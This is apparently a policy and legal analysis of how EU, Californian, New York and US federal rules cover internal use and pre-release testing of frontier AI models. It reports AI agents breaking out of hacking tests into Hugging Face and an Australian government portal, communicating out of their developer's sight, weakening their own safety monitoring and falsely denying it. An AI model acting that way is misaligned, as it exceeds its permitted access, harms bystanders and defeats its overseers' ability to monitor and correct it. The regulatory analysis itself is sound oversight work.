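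The Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and a system is what people use, such as a model with an interface, tools and instructions. ChatGPT is a system built on OpenAI's models. The strictest rules for systems apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices. General-purpose models with "systemic risk" are subject to extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that the largest developers' main models exceed.

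### When the duties begin

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* gives the definitions from the Act's text as amended in July 2026. Placing on the market means supplying a system or model in the Union for the first time as part of a business, even for free, which is much the same as in the product liability directive. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use in the Union for its intended purpose, either to someone else or for the maker's own use. On this wording, a company can put a system into service but not a model, so a model comes under the Act only when someone places it on the market.

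Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. For example, a university might train and use a small model only to study how models store facts. The exemption lasts as long as research remains the only purpose.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model until the company places it on the market or puts it into service. This exemption is much broader because it includes commercial work. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and developers must still obey other EU law, such as the rules on personal data. According to *Recital 25* of the preamble, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

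Article 2(8)'s exemption for research is reasonable if the research stays in the laboratory, where it can hurt few outsiders. But a model that can reach the internet can harm strangers before it has any customers. The cumulative standard counts that harm in full, but the exemption may leave it outside the Act entirely.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to make it simpler to apply. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and left both research exemptions unchanged. Lawmakers signed it on 8 July, two days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, so they could not have responded to the incident.

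### Tests on the public

The Act comes closest to the rules for drug trials when a company tests a high-risk system on real people. For example, a company that wants to try its hiring software on real applicants before selling it must send a testing plan to a national authority under Article 60. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may begin, unless national law requires explicit permission. American drug sponsors also wait 30 days. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the software's decisions.

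Article 61 requires informed consent. The company must tell applicants what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason. Police work is exempt where asking for consent would defeat the test, but then the test must not harm the people involved.

If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and reduce the danger immediately. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. Unlike the stopping rules in drug trials, this rule has no threshold the company sets in advance, and it applies only after something has gone wrong.

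Article 60 also makes the company liable for any damage the test causes, but only under "applicable Union and national liability law", so it creates no new right to compensation. The European product liability directive may not apply, because it covers only products on the market or in service, and the AI Act treats a properly run real-world test as neither. A court could still apply the directive, because it has its own definitions. If the court did not, an injured person would usually have to prove fault, as many people injured in drug trials do.

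Consent also protects only participants. If a hospital tests software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, a patient who refuses to take part may still wait longer because the software puts a participant ahead of them.

The 2026 amendments allow more real-world tests. Article 60 originally covered uses such as hiring and lending, and now also covers high-risk products such as medical devices. For vehicles, aircraft and some other products with their own safety laws, governments may allow real-world tests under national frameworks after notifying the Commission of those frameworks. The frameworks must protect health and safety, but companies testing self-driving cars can hardly get consent from everyone on the street.

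### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a developer builds and tests a system under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan. The authority can suspend the test if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk. Under Article 57, the developer remains liable for damage to third parties, but authorities may not fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and accepts their guidance in good faith.

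This is close to the arrangement for American pilots, who can avoid a penalty by reporting a mistake but get no protection after an accident. A developer in a sandbox can admit to problems without risking a fine, but it still owes victims for any damage done during the test, even if the system later succeeds.

The amendments let the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, open a Union-level sandbox for certain systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Small companies have priority, but a large developer could in principle use it to test a new agent. The developer might see little reason to, because if Article 2(8) already exempts its closed tests, it gains nothing from the sandbox's promise of immunity from fines. A narrower exemption would make the sandbox more attractive.

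### Duties that reach back before release

Article 55 covers the development of models with systemic risk as well as the finished product. Providers, the companies that develop models and place them on the market, must test these models and protect them against theft. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the "development", release or use of the model, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control and cyber offence, according to Fortune (2026), and the July incidents involved both.

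Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage that uses most of the computing power. If the same company trains the model further, before or after release, it still counts as the same model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks over a model's whole life, and should continue developing, releasing or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable. They also tell the AI Office how they use the model to develop or oversee other models. The Code has limited legal force, and the 2026 amendments confirm that following it creates no presumption that a company has obeyed the Act.

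The Code also sets deadlines for a first report after a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

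act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The same is true in drug trials. Because the deadline depends on what the company knows, a developer that monitors its tests badly gets more time. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, so if the Code applied, the five days would have started only then. The Act's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm, so the forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in late May probably didn't qualify.

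These duties have a serious gap because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 55 mentions risks from development, but it can hardly apply to a model that doesn't yet meet that definition. The two provisions are most consistent if release brings the earlier stages under review, so that a company placing a model on the market must be able to show that it managed the risks of building it. A company that never releases its model would face no such review, and a dangerous prototype kept inside the company could escape duties that apply to a safer model with customers.

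Even the duty to report incidents is uncertain. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one for future incidents.

### Does the Act cover internal use?

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. The Act doesn't directly mention such internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, gives four arguments that the Act covers it and three that it doesn't.

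The most convincing of the four relies on the definition of putting into service, which expressly includes supply for the maker's own use. If a Californian company gives an internal coding agent to its engineers in Dublin, it has supplied a system for its own use in the Union. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based. However, the meaning of "in the Union" is still unsettled, and a company could try to avoid the rule by not giving the agent to its European staff.

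Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as placing on the market. Placing on the market requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which the EU's deforestation regulation defines to include use in a company's own business. The Commission's guidelines also list some internal uses among their examples of placing a model on the market. Pistillo doubts this reading because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between the two terms. The guidelines' example is also fairly narrow, since it concerns internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights.

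The remaining two arguments don't depend on supply. The Act covers anyone in the Union who uses an AI system professionally, which could include a developer's own staff. It also covers foreign companies if the system's output is used in the Union, as when an AI agent in California does research and sends the results to the company's staff in Paris. These arguments would bring more companies under the Act but might achieve little, because the duties in Article 55 fall on providers of models. A company that only uses a system has few duties unless the system is high-risk.

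The first objection is that putting into service applies only to systems, while the models that matter most come under the Act only when a company places them on the market. Pistillo answers it in steps:

1. The models that leading developers use internally are usually general-purpose models.
2. To do useful work, such a model needs tools, permissions and software, which make it part of an AI system.
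3. A company that gives this system to its staff in the Union puts it into service.
4. Under Recital 97 of the preamble, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
5. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply.

Pistillo adds that the Act would otherwise cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on a powerful general-purpose model, which would be a strange result for a law about risk.

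The fourth step is the most doubtful, because a preamble can help explain a law but can't override its articles. Pistillo relies on this principle to set aside Recital 109, which appears to offer researchers a wider exemption than Article 2(6) does. Recital 97 is easier to defend, since it explains a term without contradicting an article. But it also excludes a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The law firm Weil concludes that the Act generally doesn't cover internal use that meets those conditions. A model that drafts minutes for staff meetings would probably fall outside the Act, but one that writes the code for the company's commercial chatbot may well be essential to a product. Pistillo's conclusion therefore looks right for the uses that matter most.

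The second objection is that a developer's internal models serve scientific research, which Article 2(6) exempts. Pistillo replies that the exemption covers only models built and used solely for science, and that the preamble treats product-oriented research separately. The Act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows definitions from the EU's chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to display a particular fault so that researchers can study it is scientific research, while using a model to make the company's chips run more efficiently is product-oriented research.

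The analogy is helpful but imprecise. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that the Commission may choose a broader definition. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a discovery about how models learn can be used in a product a year later.

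The third objection relies on Article 2(8), but that exemption ends when the company puts the system into service. If internal use counts as putting a system into service, Article 2(8) exempts only the work done before that use. Pistillo concludes that the Act exempts a model while the company is building it and covers it once the company uses it, internally or externally, unless the only use is scientific.

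This is a good case for regulating internal use but a much weaker one for regulating tests. A company that gives a model to its engineers as a tool has started using it, whereas a company that tests the model's hacking ability is still finding out what it can do, which is what Article 2(8) describes. The July tests may therefore remain exempt even if Pistillo is right on every point.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

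The Commission hasn't accepted that conclusion. It told MLex (2026) in September that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. By then the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies around the world, its first regulatory step under the Act.

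In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies over the break-ins. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

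Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No investigation had formally opened by 6 December. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU. Google had admitted in September that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), but the reported plans for formal cases mention only OpenAI and Anthropic.

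Several lawyers say the research exemption puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. The table lists ways the Commission could respond to this argument in OpenAI's case.

| Possible argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, went on the market that month, so Article 55 covers risks from its development | The unreleased prototype did most of the damage |
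| The prototype came from the same pre-training run as a released model, so both count as one model | Outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained it |
| OpenAI was already using the prototype for its own work in the Union | Testing a model isn't ordinary use, and the use may have been elsewhere |
| The test affected people's rights, so it wasn't "purely internal" under Recital 97 | The recital is about internal processes, and a preamble can't override Article 2(8) |
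| The agents reached real systems, so this was real-world testing, which Article 2(8) doesn't exempt | The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay isolated |

The first two arguments seem best because they rely on duties the companies already have for models on the market. The Commission could argue that OpenAI failed to assess the risks of developing a model it was about to sell, without having to prove that the break-in itself was a kind of release. Bloomberg's sources described something close to this, a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's information requests could also settle the factual question in the second row.

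OpenAI could also describe the prototype as a research model and invoke Article 2(6). Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that OpenAI's own report calls it an "internal-only research model", and warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. But OpenAI has said that it uses these tests to choose safeguards for its products, so science was probably not the sole purpose.

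Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. This is a strong argument about the law's purpose, which European courts consider. It fits the text less well, since an escaped agent hasn't been supplied to anyone. Treating every escape as a release would also make a company's liability for fines depend on an accident, when its failure came earlier, in how it set up and monitored the test.

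Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks regulating the most advanced models should be enough. But he thinks the Commission's promise to look at each case doesn't give companies legal certainty. If the exemption covers an escape, he says, lawmakers must update the Act. In his view, the risk arises when the technology becomes available, whether or not the company has offered it to the public.

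### What a fine could achieve

Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The limit depends on the company's size, not on the harm, though the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted when setting a fine. None of the money goes to Hugging Face or to the people whose data the agents reached.

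Timing may also be an obstacle. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine companies only from 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press points out. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks before that date. The company could argue that a fine for the break-in would be retroactive, because the penalty wasn't yet in force. The Commission would have a stronger case if it fined a failure that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment or an incomplete answer to its requests.

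Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that fines are the most the AI Office can impose and that it can't keep models off the European market, but the second claim understates its powers. But withdrawal is no use against a prototype that was never on sale. An order to monitor risky tests would help more, provided the Commission can show that the Act applies.

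If the cases fail because of the exemption, lawmakers could close the gap without regulating all research. Article 52 already requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, and companies can usually predict this before training ends. Lawmakers could make the duties to assess risk and report incidents begin at the same point, even for a model the company never intends to release. University laboratories with small models would keep their exemption, and the few companies able to train the largest models would be accountable for what happens during development.

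## American laws and bills: internal use, incident reports and release approval

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have avoided much of the gap in the EU AI Act, because the bill's duties began before a developer started training a model. The governor vetoed it. California and New York have since passed milder laws that deal with internal use mainly through published plans and confidential summaries. The federal debate is mostly about whether the government should be able to block a release.

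### SB 1047: duties before training

The vetoed bill SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written protocol for how to test the model and when to shut it down.

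The developer also had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It had to do this before releasing the model or using it internally for anything except training, "reasonable evaluation" or legal compliance. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer couldn't go ahead. An engineer's first use of a model as a coding tool would therefore have needed the same assessment as a public launch.

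OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 might have been exempt from that assessment because they were evaluations, though a court could doubt whether a test is reasonable if nobody monitors it. The duties that began before training had no exception for evaluations.

The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm and involve, for example, a model acting on its own or a critical failure of the developer's controls. The forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in late May 2026 fits the second condition well. If it also demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, the attorney general would have received a report at least five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

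Courts could have ordered a developer to stop, and the attorney general could have sued for damages. Fines would have applied to violations that harmed people, damaged property, led to theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $200 million in computing to train, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

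In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. The first objection has some force. The second implies regulating models by where they are used, which doesn't help with a prototype that has no users. OpenAI's prototype did its damage during a test, so a law based on the setting of use would probably have missed it.

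### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later, which took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use and from models that get around human oversight. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. When it releases a model, it must publish a report on the model's risks and how it tested for them. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report dangers or violations.

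Requiring companies to keep their own promises lets the rules change as fast as the technology does. It also gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer whose framework commits it to monitoring every hacking test can be fined for missing one, while a developer that promises only "appropriate oversight" faces far less risk of a fine.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, release or operate one of these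 models in New York without filing a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and people the state can contact. Developers also share the cost of the office that enforces the law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When duties begin | Before training | Once training has begun | Once training has begun, with registration |
| Rule for internal use | No use beyond testing if the risk is unreasonable | Follow the company's own framework | Follow the company's own framework |
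| What triggers an incident report | A demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm | Usually a death, an injury or a catastrophe | The same as in California |
| Who must be told, and when | Attorney general, within 72 hours | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| Who can stop the work | A court, at the attorney general's request | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law, if the developer has registered |
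| Maximum fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Who pays victims | The developer, if the attorney general wins damages | The law adds no compensation | The law adds no compensation |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's 72-hour period may also start earlier than California's 15-day period, because it begins once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. But both laws define incidents in the same narrow way, so New York will mostly get earlier reports of the same few events.

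Losing control of a model, or having one stolen, counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a developer's models caused 3,000 separate break-ins costing $500,000 each, a cumulative standard would count the full $1.5 billion of damage, but no single break-in would come near the $1 billion threshold.

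Developers must also report a model that deceives them to defeat their controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could be asked to report the July break-in under this rule, because the agents communicated out of its sight during a test of hacking, not deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents weren't deliberately hiding anything from it, or that the risk of catastrophe hadn't changed.

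A later disclosure comes closer. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. Even in these cases, the developer is the first to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has grown.

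### The breach that Australia learned of in September

These definitions would cover little, as the OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal shows. The government heard about the break-in at least two months later. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

If the effects were minor, neither state law would normally require a report. If one did, the report would go to an office in California or New York. Neither law requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system its model entered, though data protection laws may, depending on what the model accessed. Telling the organisation matters because it can act soonest, by changing passwords and checking what is missing.

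SB 1047 had the same omission, though its broader definition might have led to a report to the attorney general. A short rule would fix this by requiring developers to tell a computer's owner within a few days of learning that their model entered it without permission, regardless of the damage.

### Federal proposals: who may release a model

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order says that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the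 government's request. Lawfare describes this as licensing in practice, which seems fair.

A 30-day review comes late in a model's development. It would have covered only the last sixth of the time OpenAI used GPT-4 internally before releasing it, and it would never cover a prototype that a company doesn't plan to release. The administration has refused to publish information about the framework, as The Information reported in November, so outsiders can't tell whether a company's earlier conduct affects the outcome.

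Congress has three main proposals, none of which was law on 4 December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

This is a large change from the summer. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The act would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter requirements for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin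 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. Her version is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In effect, it would make the administration's current practice law. The requirement resembles drug approval, but drug law also controls the trials that come before approval.

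Requiring approval only for release could increase the risk from internal use. If a company needs permission to sell a model but not to use it, its own staff can use the model with fewer safeguards while it waits. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies may hold back their best systems anyway, because a model that speeds up AI research can be worth more inside the company than on sale. They recommended testing models for covert pursuit of their own goals before internal use, and limiting which staff can use them and for what. A regulator that approves releases could ask for evidence that companies had done both, which would give it some influence over the earlier stages when a company wants to sell the model eventually.

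Of these texts, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, covers the period before release most extensively. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the final text covers models under test, it could give Hugging Face a legal claim, which product liability law probably doesn't. It would be the only one of these texts to directly address who compensates bystanders.

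The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants, which is a precedent for having them on site at AI developers. Inspectors at a developer could see a failed test on the day it happened. It would be hard to find people who understand the work and don't want a job at the company they are inspecting. Most of the draft's measures also would not start for 18 months, and by then developers may have replaced their current models.

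Its prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. A White House group called the SI Force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. How much the auditors learn about internal use will depend on what the companies are required to show them.

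### What regulators can't see

Applying the cumulative standard requires measuring both the harm done and the amount of use at every stage. For internal models, almost all of this information must come from the developer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three gaps in the current rules.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act call for developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could mean hundreds of engineers using the model daily, or a single agent with access to the code that trains the next model. Lawmakers could define it by function, such as whether the company relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. They could also set a threshold for the total computing used to run the model. A threshold is easier to check, but it might miss a small deployment that does something dangerous. It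 seems the better trigger for a simple reporting duty, since including a harmless model only adds some paperwork.

An assessment of an internal model can go out of date quickly. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it a little every day and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the model could be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment under the company's own criteria. The next quarterly summary might not mention this. Changes in what a model can do, or in what staff allow it to do, would be better triggers for a new assessment than the calendar alone.

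**Dependence on the developer's account.** California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to check them. New York's register shows officials which companies to watch but not which internal models those companies have. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and the model itself. But officials have to know a model exists before they can ask for it, and the bill's ban on releasing a model without complying has no effect on a company that never releases it.

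The paper treats employees who report problems as essential for this reason. California protects some of these employees, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. That is a strange omission, because the law depends on what companies choose to write down.

### What developers could disclose

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what these summaries should contain. They include any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. Their list covers the models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. If developers can't manage all of it, four items come first:

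- The worrying behaviours that the developer watches for, and how it plans to respond to them.
- How far the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models.
- The safeguards on the internal models.
- The share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews, and how.

They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the developer's use of its models changes significantly. That would largely solve the problem of outdated assessments, although the developer would still decide which changes are significant.

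The four items would help an outsider judge how careful a developer is now, but none of them is a count of what has gone wrong. Charnock and colleagues say elsewhere that reports of recent incidents would help outsiders judge how often risks turn into events, but they don't include these reports in their priorities. Anyone applying the cumulative standard would have to put them first.

Disclosure also carries risks. Details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. Companies could feel pressure to move much of their computing into automated research if they learn that a rival has done so. A company with weak controls might justify them by pointing to a competitor whose controls are weaker. Charnock and colleagues propose handling most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details only to regulators and trusted evaluators.

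Confidentiality works for concerns about trade secrets and security. It works less well for the most awkward risk, which is that a company may avoid examining itself closely if it has to disclose what it finds. Confidentiality spares the company public embarrassment, but a regulator may still act on damaging findings.

They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because written reports can later be compared with the facts. This seems optimistic, since the maximum fine in California is $1 million and few outsiders can make the comparison. Outside checks are more convincing. The evaluation group METR has assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' agreement. One of its staff, David Rein, also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A law could make such access compulsory,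 so that the companies with the most to hide couldn't refuse it.

### Why a longer list can mean a safer company

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A developer that has published none may look better only because it hasn't searched for cases. OpenAI's agents may have behaved worse in May and June, or its investigators may have searched those months hardest after the July break-in.

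The published list is probably also incomplete. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to California's attorney general, and if the list covers the same kind of event, it contains fewer than a quarter of them.

California's first public report on incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Both will contain only anonymised, combined figures, so people outside government will be able to see roughly how many serious incidents the industry reported, but not how many each developer caused.

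The number of incidents a company reports is roughly

reported incidents = real incidents × share it finds × share it discloses

Suppose two developers disclose every incident they find. Developer C has 60 incidents in a year and finds 90 percent of them, so it reports 54. Developer D has 200 and finds 10 percent, so it reports 20. The safer company therefore appears almost three times as dangerous as the other.

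An auditor could correct for this by planting harmless fake incidents in each company's records and counting how many its monitors catch.

| | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 54 | 20 |
| Planted incidents caught | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Estimated real incidents | 60 | 200 |
| Range, allowing for chance in the planted test | 56 to 69 | 92 to 600 |

D's range is very wide because an auditor can't measure a low detection rate precisely with 50 tries, but its lowest plausible figure is still above C's highest. If planted incidents are easier to spot than real ones, as they may be when a capable model is trying to hide what it did, the method makes the totals too low, and D's true total would be even higher.

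Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake have a related method. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose a company's monitors find 40 incidents, and an auditor who searches the same logs independently finds 30, of which 20 are on the company's list. The auditor has found half of the company's 40 incidents again. If her search caught half of all the incidents too, her 30 are half of the total:

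estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the company and the auditor have found 50 different incidents, so about 10 remain undiscovered. If only 5 of the auditor's 30 had been on the company's list, the estimated total would be 240. These estimates assume that the two searches don't tend to miss the same incidents. If both rely on reading a model's written reasoning, both will miss whatever the model doesn't write down, and the estimate will be too low.

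The corrected totals still have to be adjusted for the amount of use. If D ran its agents for ten times as many hours as C, D's 200 incidents would amount to a lower hourly rate than C's 60. Severity matters too, since one intrusion into a hospital's systems could do more harm than a hundred incidents in which an agent reached a forbidden website and did nothing there.

Even if the count is corrected, developers will still be tempted to look less carefully for incidents, because newspapers and customers will go on comparing raw totals. Regulators could reduce that temptation by treating near misses and harm differently, as the reporting programme for American pilots does. A near miss reported by the developer could count as evidence of good monitoring, while harm to outsiders would count fully against it. If the victim noticed first, as Hugging Face did, that would also count against the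 developer's monitoring.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are partly compatible with this, since they fine developers for failing to report an incident, not for having one. Reports under these laws would be more useful if each stated when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the people affected were told. A long delay before discovery suggests poor monitoring, while a long delay between discovery and telling those affected suggests the developer was reluctant to disclose the incident.
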